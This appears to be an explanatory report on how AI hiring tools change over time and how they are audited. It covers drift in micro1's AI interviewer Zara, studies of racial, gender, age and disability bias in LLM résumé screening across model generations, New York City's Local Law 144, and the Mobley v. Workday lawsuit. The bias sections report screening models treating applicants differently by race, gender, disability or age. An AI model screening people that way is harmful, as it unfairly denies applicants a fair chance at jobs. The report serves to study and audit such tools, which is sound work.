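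Critical failures followed a different pattern. Zhang and Esposito estimate that they rose from 2.8% of interviews in late March to a peak of 6.3% around 9 May, then fell to 2.5% by 10 August. An applicant in early May was therefore more than twice as likely to have a seriously faulty interview as an applicant in late March, even though the index was higher in May. Comparing only March with August would not have shown this rise.

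The firm's summary showed no critical failures in the final batch, on 24 August, but that batch had only 35 recordings. If the true rate were still 2.5%, a batch of that size would contain no failures about 41% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the problem had gone.

Poor synchronisation accounted for 73% of critical failures, but some of these may have been recording faults. When an applicant lost the connection and rejoined, a second recording could overwrite the first. A reviewer watching the damaged file might have blamed the interviewer for a fault that the applicant never experienced.

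The index also missed a serious problem in a version that micro1 was testing before release. Between May and early July, the version's average rating for overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while its index barely moved. The reviewer had evidently noticed something that the checklist did not cover. A firm that had dropped the overall-impression question as too subjective would have lost this warning. The version never reached applicants, although the records do not show whether the low ratings were the reason.

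### Movement between releases

micro1 changed the live version of Zara three times during the study. The table compares the two batches after each release with the two before it.

| Release | Change in index | Change in critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| 12 April | +0.20 | +4.7 points |
| 16 July | 0.00 | −0.8 points |
| 29 July | +0.12 | −0.7 points |

The April release included a rewritten audio component and removed several hundred lines of instructions. It may have both improved the conversation and introduced a new fault. But each comparison rests on only four batches, which is too few to show that a release caused the changes that coincided with it.

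The largest jump in the index, a rise of 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, although micro1 had released nothing for seven weeks. Zhang and Esposito offer three possible explanations. Someone may have changed a setting or instructions stored outside the code that the change log covers. The company that supplies the underlying model may have altered it without changing its name. Or the applicants may have changed, since the share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% in March to 27% in May.

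The third explanation would mean that the agent had not drifted at all. It fits the whole record less well, because most of the families that improved were ones that engineers had worked on. It could still explain the May jump, but the recordings include no details of the job or the applicant that would let the researchers check. If micro1 had labelled each recording with the type of job, the researchers could have compared software interviews in early May with those in June.

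### How long an evaluation stays valid

*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) warns that evidence about an AI system can become obsolete within months or even weeks. Zhang and Esposito estimated the period for one agent. Their model lets the agent's state move between batches:

θ(next batch) = θ(this batch) + η

The change η averages zero, and its variance grows by q for each week between the two batches. The drift rate q therefore measures how quickly the agent's behaviour changes unpredictably. To estimate it, the researchers left out the changes across the three releases, because a firm knows when it releases a new version and can test again immediately. The remaining changes had a standard deviation of 0.086 a week, so q is 0.086², or about 0.0074.

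Suppose micro1 stopped evaluating Zara and released nothing new. If P is the variance of the error in its last evaluation, then after h weeks the variance of its error about the agent's current state is:

P + qh

Their forecasts imply a P of about 0.003, so the firm starts with a typical error of about 0.05 standard deviations. Upward and downward movements partly cancel, so the uncertainty grows with the square root of time. The typical error reaches 0.18 after four weeks, 0.25 after eight and 0.30 after twelve.

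The researchers set the threshold at 0.20, the size of the change around the April release, which was the largest of the three. The typical error reaches 0.20 when its square, 0.003 + 0.0074h, equals 0.04, which happens at an h of about five weeks. By then there is about a one-in-three chance that the agent has moved at least 0.20 from its last measured state, in either direction, so the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as April's had occurred.

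Fourteen batches are too few to estimate the drift rate precisely, and the five weeks could be wrong by a wide margin.

| Weekly drift, in standard deviations | Weeks until the error reaches 0.20 |
|---|---|
| 0.041 (low end of the 95% interval) | 21 |
| 0.086 (best estimate) | 5 |
| 0.180 (high end) | 1 |

The result also depends heavily on the jump in late May. When the researchers left out that jump as well, the estimated drift fell to zero, though the upper limit was still 0.151 a week, which would make an evaluation outdated in under two weeks. Zara's behaviour therefore probably changed in a few steps rather than becoming steadily less predictable. The five-week figure is better understood as a rough warning about unexplained steps than as the time an evaluation stays valid. Another agent would need its own estimate.

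Even so, the result makes annual testing look infrequent, because an agent that can change noticeably within a fortnight, without a new release, could change many times in a year. New York City's *Requirements for automated employment decision tools* allow an employer to rely on a bias audit up to a year old. Such an audit doesn't measure interview quality, though, and its results may go out of date faster or more slowly.

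Changes to an agent, as well as fixed dates, can determine when to test it again. *R-BED* (2026) proposes a register that gives every test result a review-by date and lists the model, instructions, tools and memory it applies to. A change to one of these can prompt a human review or a new test, depending on how large the change is and how much the result relied on that part. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) adds changes in the agent's workload to the events that may invalidate a result. These triggers work only if someone records the change. Nothing in micro1's change log explained the late-May jump, so only a review-by date would have caught it.

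### The best interval between evaluations

Frequent evaluation keeps a firm's information current but costs money, and the best interval between evaluations balances the two. If each batch costs c and the firm runs one every h weeks, it spends c/h a week on evaluation.

Between batches, the firm makes decisions with increasingly old information. If each batch is large enough to give an almost exact reading, the variance of the firm's error starts near zero and grows to qh just before the next batch, so it averages qh/2. Let k be the weekly cost of one unit of variance. A firm whose mistakes harm many applicants should choose a high k. The average cost of outdated information is then kqh/2 a week, and the total is:

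weekly cost = c/h + kqh/2

Waiting slightly longer saves c/h² on batches and adds kq/2 in errors. The total is lowest when these are equal, and solving c/h² = kq/2 for h gives:

h = √(2c/(kq))

If a batch costs $800 and kq is 100, the best interval is √(1,600/100), or four weeks. If the drift rate quadruples, kq becomes 400 and the best interval falls to two weeks. The table shows the total weekly cost of different choices.

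| Interval | Weekly cost, kq = 100 | Weekly cost, kq = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $850 | $1,000 |
| 2 weeks | $500 | **$800** |
| 4 weeks | **$400** | $1,000 |
| 8 weeks | $500 | $1,700 |

If testing every four weeks would be best, testing every two or eight weeks raises the total by only a quarter. This tolerance is useful because the firm will rarely know q well. For Zara, uncertainty about drift alone would leave the best interval uncertain by a factor of more than four.

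Zhang and Esposito do not calculate the best evaluation interval for micro1, because they did not know what a batch or an error cost. The company paid its reviewers $7,806 a month, or about $1,800 a week. At the best interval, evaluation and outdated information cost the same amount per week. If reviewers' pay was the main expense, a fortnightly schedule was therefore right only if outdated information also cost micro1 about $1,800 a week. The formula does not determine whether that figure should include the harm to applicants, who do not appear in the firm's accounts.

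The formula also assumes that the firm acts on what it learns. To show how much this matters, the study gives the example of a firm that suspects two faults, only one of which is real. The real fault costs the firm 10, and each repair costs 1.

| Repairs the firm can make | Expected gain without an evaluation | Gain with an evaluation | Value of the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
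| One | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Two | 8 | 9 | 1 |

Evaluation is most useful when the firm can fix some of the problems it finds but not all of them. micro1 received findings every fortnight but changed the live agent only three times in five months. Critical failures had more than doubled by early May, but the next release did not come until mid-July. Faster repairs might have helped applicants more than extra batches of evaluation.

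### Checking the scores against complaints

Reviewers might reward things applicants do not care about, so Zhang and Esposito compared the scores with support tickets. From 5 May to 17 September, applicants filed an average of 46 tickets a day about interviews, and users filed 312 about other technical problems. The technical tickets served as a comparison because they passed through the same system, so any general change in traffic or in how staff sorted tickets would have affected them too.

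Interview tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to technical tickets. Their total number did not clearly fall, but the number of interviews roughly doubled, and tickets per interview fell by about 7% a month. Both declines are consistent with the reviewers' finding that interviews improved.

The agreement between the scores and the tickets is only modest support, because both moved fairly steadily in one direction, as many unrelated things do over a summer. The ticket record also began only days before critical failures peaked, so it cannot confirm that they had risen in April. Some applicants may not complain to a company that is deciding whether to recommend them. Referrals also fell from 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April to 44% for jobs posted in August, and the researchers suggest that people without a contact at the firm may complain more readily. If so, the true improvement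 was larger than the tickets show. Complaints are also much more likely to reveal a frozen video than a skill rating one level too low.

The study cannot show that the evaluation programme caused the improvement, because micro1 evaluated Zara throughout and had no unevaluated version to compare it with. Engineers might have fixed the same faults anyway, and no entry in the change log mentions a reviewer's finding. Zhang and Esposito instead calculate how much of the improvement the programme must have caused to pay for itself. In September, applicants filed an estimated 428 fewer interview tickets than they would have if the May ratio had continued. If each ticket costs $100 to handle, the programme covers its cost if it caused at least 18% of that reduction. The average reduction from June to September was much smaller, so the September figure overstates the programme's value over the whole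 summer.

### Whether the right applicants advanced

An interview can run smoothly and still produce a bad rating. The index measures the quality of the conversation and the connection, not whether the best applicants or a fair mix of them reached the next stage.

An earlier study, *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), did examine selection, in two randomised experiments with micro1's AI interviewer. After each interview, a language model rates the applicant's skills from "Not Familiar" to "Senior", and recruiters see the ratings in a report. In one experiment, 1,108 applicants completed the interview, but recruiters saw reports for only half of them. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted applicants without knowing which recruiters had seen a report. Of those shortlisted with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those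 shortlisted without it.

The margin of error for the difference is wide, roughly 1 to 34 percentage points. Two of the four authors worked at micro1. The jobs were junior technical roles, where the researchers expect an AI interview to help most, and they did not measure how well people later performed at work. Unlike the study of Zara, the experiment had a comparison group, but it measured the benefit at only one point in time, so it cannot show whether the ratings later drifted.

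Drift in the ratings could affect many applicants. In the second experiment, about 6,400 applicants completed the interview and 287 met the platform's passing threshold of at least "Mid-level" on each of three technical skills. Recruiters could choose anyone but concentrated on those who had passed. If a new version of the rating model were slightly stricter about "Mid-level", applicants could lose their chance of a job while the index of interview quality stayed the same.

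micro1 could test for this more easily than it can test the interviews themselves. It has transcripts, and it can give the same transcripts to each new version of the rating model, as an insurer would with its stored claims. Aka and colleagues had an outside developer judge 60 transcripts, who agreed with the AI on whether applicants had shown any proficiency in 96% of cases. Those 60 could form the start of a fixed case set with independent answers. To find out whether a change in the ratings also favoured one group over another, micro1 would need to link the ratings to applicants' characteristics and carry out a bias audit.

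## Racial bias in résumé screening across model generations

An employer that moves its résumé screener to a newer model may change which applicants get through, even if it keeps the same instructions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models released over three years on identical applications from Black and White candidates. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured applicants with distinctively White names. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured them, and nine significantly favoured applicants with distinctively Black names. This is good evidence that replacing a model can change decisions, but the applicants were fictitious and the study did not follow any employer's tool through an update, so it does not show that anyone lost a job.

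### The paired-résumé method

Economists developed paired-résumé tests to detect discrimination by employers. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and those with White names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black names. In 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a distinctively Black name lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues cite a gap of 1.6 points, adjusted for employer and occupation.

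Gao and colleagues had language models screen job applicants. They took 6,006 real entry-level job postings and created four pairs of profiles for each, or 24,024 pairs. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model received one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering the applicant a phone interview.

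Only pairs in which the two profiles received different answers affect the gap. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named profile got a "yes", c the number in which only the Black-named profile did, and n the total number of pairs, then:

gap = (b − c) / n

For GPT-3.5-turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, so the gap was 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If names made no difference, these pairs should split about evenly, and chance can't plausibly explain a split this uneven. Claude 3 Haiku's pairs split 1,099 to 1,183, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

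Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the tool selected about half of real applicants, an auditor would need about 9,800 people in each group to reliably detect a gap of two percentage points. About 1,100 pairs would be enough if the two decisions in a pair differed as often as they did with GPT-3.5-turbo.

### What changed after 2023

The table gives the results for eight of the fourteen models. Positive gaps favour White or male applicants, and negative gaps favour Black or female applicants. An asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically significant.

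| Model | Release | Callback rate in the race test | Race gap, in points | Gender gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
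| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

OpenAI's models went from favouring White applicants, to slightly favouring Black applicants, to showing no detectable gap. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku had no significant racial gap, but the later Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured Black applicants by 0.70 points. Meta's two Llama models differ greatly in size as well as date, so comparing them gives little evidence about change over time.

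An employer that switched from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini would have shifted the racial gap by 2.7 points. It would also have cut the callback rate from 91% to about half, which would affect far more applicants of every group. But callback rates are less stable than the gaps. GPT-oss-120b called back 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, and the paper does not explain the difference.

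A gap near zero can also hide many changed decisions. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two profiles in 1,775 pairs (7%), but the differences favoured each group almost equally often. Either particular names mattered or the model's answers varied by chance. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and treated the answers as deterministic, but Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, caution that some variation remains at that setting. A null test, which submits the same profile and name twice, would have measured this variation.

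### The alignment explanation

Gao and colleagues suggest that the cause is post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and human preferences. In their account, early models reproduced a preference for White applicants from their original training data, developers then overcorrected, and better methods later made models more neutral.

The first step rests on a single model from 2023, so an audit of other models from that year could overturn it. The last step fits OpenAI's models but not GLM-5.1, the newest in the audit, which has the second-largest gap in favour of Black applicants. Gao and colleagues also report that models favouring Black applicants tend to favour women, which would suggest a common cause, but the correlation in their published figures is only about 0.3 and disappears without GPT-3.5-turbo.

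*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) proposes comparing the same model before and after post-training as a cleaner test. Wang, Shen and Thaler made this comparison for ten pairs of models in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026). Post-training increased the advantage for Black candidates about fivefold, which supports overcorrection. But the models already slightly favoured Black candidates before post-training, which is evidence against a pro-White starting point.

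That evidence is weaker than it looks, because qualifications also had almost no effect on the models' decisions before post-training. The models may have been bad at the task, and part of the fivefold increase may come from the models learning to use the information in an application. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) also found that post-training shifted decisions towards Black candidates. Before post-training, some models favoured Black candidates and others favoured White candidates, with almost no difference on average.

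Other groups fared worse. In the experiments by Wang, Shen and Thaler, post-trained models selected disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates, a penalty that post-training had more than doubled. *Monocultural Biases* found that post-training also increased the penalty for candidates over 40. An employer therefore can't assume that an update that narrows the racial gap makes the model fairer overall.

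*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a 2025 audit in which leading models, including GPT-4o, scored more than 360,000 résumés. The models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women, which further complicates the idea of a simple reversal. Gao and colleagues combined men and women when measuring racial gaps, so opposite effects like these could partly cancel out in their results.

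### How the test affects the result

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and found no significant racial or ethnic differences after correcting for the number of comparisons. They estimated the callback gap at 0.2 points, with a margin of error that rules out anything much above 0.5. This is compatible with the smaller gaps that Gao and colleagues found, but not with one as large as GLM-5.1's. The two audits shared only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, and Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 hiring profiles, so their result may not extend to other models or jobs.

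A candidate's place in a list also affected their ranking about as much as any demographic difference. The models nearly always recognised an obvious bias test, in which the applications were identical except for the names, and they ranked all such candidates equal. An auditor could mistake those ties for proof of fairness.

Banning ties can make a model look biased when it would rate the résumés as equal. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine open models on pairs of résumés. When the models had to choose a winner, one group appeared to be selected at 0.39 times the rate of another. When they could declare a tie, most models called nearly every pair equal and the disparity disappeared.

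The measured bias also depends on which decision the model is asked to make. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. All five gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1 to 3% on average. GPT-4o-mini estimated $899 more for men, although Gao and colleagues found that it called women back more often. Both results could be right, since a model might advance more women while expecting them to earn less. But Keita and colleagues also varied the adjectives describing each candidate, and these account for a large part of the salary gap.

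Names are only one way to signal race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several signals, including dialect and explicit statements. An audit using only one signal would have got the direction of the racial difference wrong in 32% of cases.

### Whether models choose the better candidate

A screener that picked applicants at random would have no racial gap, so an audit also needs to check whether the tool recognises qualifications. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) created pairs of candidates in which one had all the other's relevant qualifications plus one, two or three more. With three extra qualifications, GPT-5 chose the better candidate at least 98% of the time. With one extra qualification, GPT-5 chose the better candidate 83 to 90% of the time and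 GPT-4o-mini 50 to 59%. In most errors, the models failed to choose between the candidates rather than choosing the weaker one.

When the models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they selected White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. This broadly agrees with Gao and colleagues. The method can generate new pairs from current job postings, so an employer could repeat the test after each update without relying on résumés that the new model may have seen in training.

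*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found that names had no significant overall effect in four open models, but that results differed greatly depending on how the models were asked for a decision. In one job, MiniMax-M3's average score for a résumé fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, but the model shortlisted it every time. A yes-or-no test like the one Gao and colleagues used could therefore miss a shift that would matter to an employer who ranks applicants by score.

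Scores are also hard to compare between models. The cut-off that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer that replaced one with the other and kept the same cut-off could unintentionally shortlist far more or far fewer people.

Small changes in presentation can have a larger effect than all of these racial gaps. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), Chen and Xiao reworded or reformatted résumés without changing the qualifications. This changed the outcome of 29 to 46% of the comparisons that small open models made between candidates. The changes did not consistently harm one group, but an applicant who lost an interview because of a résumé template would still find the decision arbitrary.

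### The impact ratio

Bias audits usually summarise a tool's decisions with an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

For example, suppose a tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The selection rates are 52% and 44%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

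This measure would not have flagged the reversal that Gao and colleagues found. GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap corresponds to a ratio of about 0.98 and Llama 3.1 8B's to about 0.93. Of the racial and gender gaps in their audit, only Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women produces a ratio below the threshold, at 0.79. The ratio depends on how selective a tool is, so a gap of two percentage points lowers it less when 91% of applicants get a callback than when 7% do.

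An impact ratio can also hide a version change during the audit period. In the following example, 1,000 people from each of two groups apply in each half of the year, and the employer replaces version A with version B on 1 July.

| Period | Group 1 selected | Group 2 selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June, version A | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 0.75 |
| July to December, version B | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 0.75 |
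| Whole year | 700 of 2,000 (35%) | 700 of 2,000 (35%) | 1.00 |

Both versions fall below 0.8, but the annual result is perfect. Results from the second half of the year don't help people in group 1 who applied in the first half.

The versions need not share the year equally for this to happen. If version A handles a share w of each group's applicants, the ratio while group 1 is behind is:

(0.4 − 0.1w) / (0.3 + 0.1w)

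This stays at or above 0.8 until w reaches 0.89, so the pooled audit would still meet the threshold if Version A handled 89% of the year's applicants.

Calculating the ratio separately for each version solves the problem if there are enough applicants. Detecting a difference between 30% and 40% reliably takes about 350 people from each group for each version. A change in the ratio could also come from a change in who applied, so an auditor also needs paired résumés.

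### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Under the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor must calculate impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median. Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants who live in the city.

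The calculations required by law leave out age and disability, although post-training appears to have increased the penalties for both. *Null Compliance* (2024) uses the term "disparate impact audit" because the law requires testing for only one kind of bias, and only for a narrow set of groups.

The auditor must be independent, which rules out anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The city does not approve auditors. A vendor may commission an audit of its own product, but DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) states that the employer is responsible for ensuring an audit takes place. Other laws determine whether a vendor is liable for discrimination, a question applicants have raised in a lawsuit against the software company Workday.

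Neither document requires a new audit when a model is updated. An employer could have its tool audited in January, switch to a new model in February and rely on the old results until the following January. A lawyer might argue that a tool with a new model is a different tool and needs its own audit, but the rule does not define when an altered tool becomes a new one.

The data requirements make it likely that an audit will combine results from different versions of a tool. Auditors normally have to use records of the tool's past decisions, and one of the rule's examples allows three years of them. They may also combine records from several employers, which may have used different versions. An employer can limit the audit to a shorter period, such as the time the current version has been in use, if the summary explains why, but it does not have to. The law requires no particular action when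 the results are poor, although employers must still comply with anti-discrimination law.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and, in findings published that December, called it "ineffective". The comptroller also criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it checked compliance (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff checked the same number and found 17 potential cases (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The city has promised improvements (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

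Published audits were already scarce. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of the websites of 267 employers with open jobs covered by the law. The search found only 14 audit reports. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if its output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrules a conclusion reached by other means. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several may fall outside the law, and outsiders cannot easily check that claim.

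### Records for a tool that changes

An audit of a changing tool has to link each decision to the version that made it. The employer's change log should record the exact model, instructions, reasoning setting and score cut-off, with the dates each was in use. The auditor could then report the number of applicants and the selection rate for each group under each version, and state where the numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

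The employer should also keep a fixed set of paired résumés, including pairs in which one candidate is clearly better qualified. It should test every new version on this set before release and keep the answers. The test should use the same kind of output as the live tool, and the record should show the order of the candidates and whether ties were allowed.

An employer that buys its screening tool would need the vendor's change log as well. The vendor could often do the whole audit better, because it knows when it changed the tool and has data on enough applicants across its customers to examine each version separately. Local Law 144 does not require the vendor to do this.

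## The Workday lawsuit over automated screening

New York City's law makes employers responsible for having their hiring tools audited, but it doesn't settle whether a vendor is liable when a tool discriminates. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in San Francisco, may help settle that. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in February 2023, alleging that its AI features disadvantage applicants who are Black, disabled or over 40. Other applicants have since joined the case. Workday denies the allegations, and no court has decided whether the features discriminated against anyone. Because the applicants allege bias rather than drift, the case is mainly relevant to who might be liable and what applicants would have to prove.

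### Mobley's account

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarises his allegation that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. He says one job was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing similar work as a contractor. He says he applied for another, at Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

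Mobley alleges that the tools learned from biased data and could infer his race from his college and his age from his graduation in 1995. Many employers also required assessments or personality tests, and he believes people with depression are likely to do worse on them.

The overnight rejection suggests that a computer sent it, but not that AI made the decision. An employer's own rule, such as a licence requirement, could trigger a rejection just as quickly. The number of rejections is also hard to interpret. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the applicants cite a Workday witness's testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting product in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. With those odds each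 time, an applicant would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of failing 100 times in a row. If the chance of an offer were only 2%, as it might be for popular jobs, 13% of applicants would fail all 100 times. Mobley's rejections are a good reason to examine the software, but they do not prove what it did.

### Legal agents and AI agents

In law, an agent is a person or company to whom someone else delegates a function, whereas an AI agent is software. Mobley is suing Workday and argues that the company became the employers' legal agent when they let its tools do part of their hiring. This argument doesn't depend on whether the tools are AI agents in the technical sense.

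The federal discrimination laws in this case apply to employers and employment agencies, not to software vendors as such, but they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. Law and the Workplace (2024) reported that Mobley had not specified in it whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both. He rewrote the complaint, and in July 2024 Lin allowed his main claims to proceed.

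Lin rejected the theory that Workday is an employment agency, because Mobley had not plausibly alleged that it finds candidates for employers or jobs for candidates. But she accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are traditional functions of an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated them to Workday. In Lin's view, the legal test depends on the function the employer delegated, regardless of whether a person or a program carries it out.

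In the order's contrasting example, an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its product took no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday could be an agent if its software helps to decide who advances. Many tools fall in between. An employer might write the job requirements, for example, while the vendor's model judges how well each applicant meets them.

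Workday argued that the words "any agent" make employers liable for what their agents do, without making the agents liable. Lin ruled that the company had raised this argument too late, and also disagreed with it. At the hearing, the court had asked about a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. An employer that didn't know would not be liable for intentional discrimination, so apparently nobody would be liable unless the vendor were liable as an agent.

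An employer can still be liable for hiring it delegates, and Connecticut now bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The agent theory therefore adds a second possible defendant.

### Disparate impact

Disparate impact means that a practice that looks neutral has a disproportionate effect on a protected group. Applicants do not have to prove that anyone intended this. They do have to show three things:

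1. The group fared significantly worse.
2. A specific practice or selection criterion is at issue.
3. That practice caused the difference.

Even then, a defendant can try to justify the practice, for example by showing that it is related to the job.

This theory suits drift better than a claim of intentional discrimination. If a model update made a tool reject older applicants more often, the vendor might not have intended the change or noticed it. But the applicants would have to connect the worse results to the tool, and probably to the updated version. Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because knowing about a harmful effect is not the same as intending it. Mobley can ask to restore those claims if evidence of intent emerges.

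Private lawsuits matter more now that the federal government has retreated from disparate-impact cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, dismissed Mobley's complaint in November 2022, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). It later supported him in court when Workday tried to have his lawsuit dismissed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In April 2025 an executive order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases lower priority, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close all such investigations. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that people can still bring these claims themselves.

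### What the court has decided

| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Dismissed the first complaint but let Mobley amend it |
| July 2024 | Allowed the agent theory and the disparate-impact claims; rejected the employment-agency theory and the claims of intentional discrimination |
| May 2025 | Gave preliminary approval to a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 and over |
| March 2026 | Held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law |
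| June 2026 | Allowed claims under California law |
| July 2026 | Refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately |

These rulings decide which claims can go ahead and how. On a motion to dismiss, a judge considers whether the allegations would support the claim if they were true. The court has not decided whether Workday was the employers' agent, whether its tools had a disparate impact, or whether they caused any of Mobley's rejections.

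The March 2026 ruling could also be overturned on appeal. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact (HR Dive, 2026). Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that Lin refused to allow an early appeal because it would not advance the litigation.

The June ruling may matter more to vendors, because under its reasoning a vendor could be liable in California even if no employer is a defendant. Workday argued that it could be liable under California law only if its customers were. Lin disagreed, relying on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes an agent directly liable for its own conduct. She also held that applicants who live outside California can sue under its law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state.

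### Suing as a group

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, in which only people who opt in take part. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". The phrase applies when Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or Workday automatically rejected the applicant.

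Candidate Skills Match, one of the disputed features, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Lin did not decide whether "good" counts as a recommendation, and told the two sides to try to agree on a definition.

Lin found that the applicants had enough in common because they all challenged one policy, Workday's use of an AI recommendation system. They did not have to show that they were qualified for every job. They can seek an order stopping the practice if they were unable to compete on equal terms and intend to apply again. Claims for money may need individual proof.

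*EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), by Seyfarth, a law firm that represents employers, objects that the court gave more weight to Mobley's claims about Workday's products than to the company's evidence. That is a fair description of the ruling, but the standard for preliminary approval is deliberately low. Approval only allows the court to notify people who might want to join, and the defendant can challenge the group again once both sides have gathered evidence.

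More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit. In September 2026 the applicants asked the court to certify nationwide classes for claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination.

### Workday's reply

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse to certify the classes and to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. In them, Workday says that it only supplies the software and made none of the disputed decisions. It argues that customers choose which features to switch on and how to configure them, and that their own recruiters and managers decide whom to reject. On this argument, the court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday acted as an agent.

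This argument is strong for employers that left the features off or ignored the results, but weaker for those whose recruiters relied on them. If 400 people apply for a job and the recruiter reads only the 30 applications rated "strong", the recruiter still chooses whom to interview, but the software's ratings have already excluded the other 370 applicants.

Workday also told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. If true, this would help rebut a claim of intentional discrimination, but it would not rule out disparate impact, because a model with no field for age or health can still respond to a graduation year or a gap in employment.

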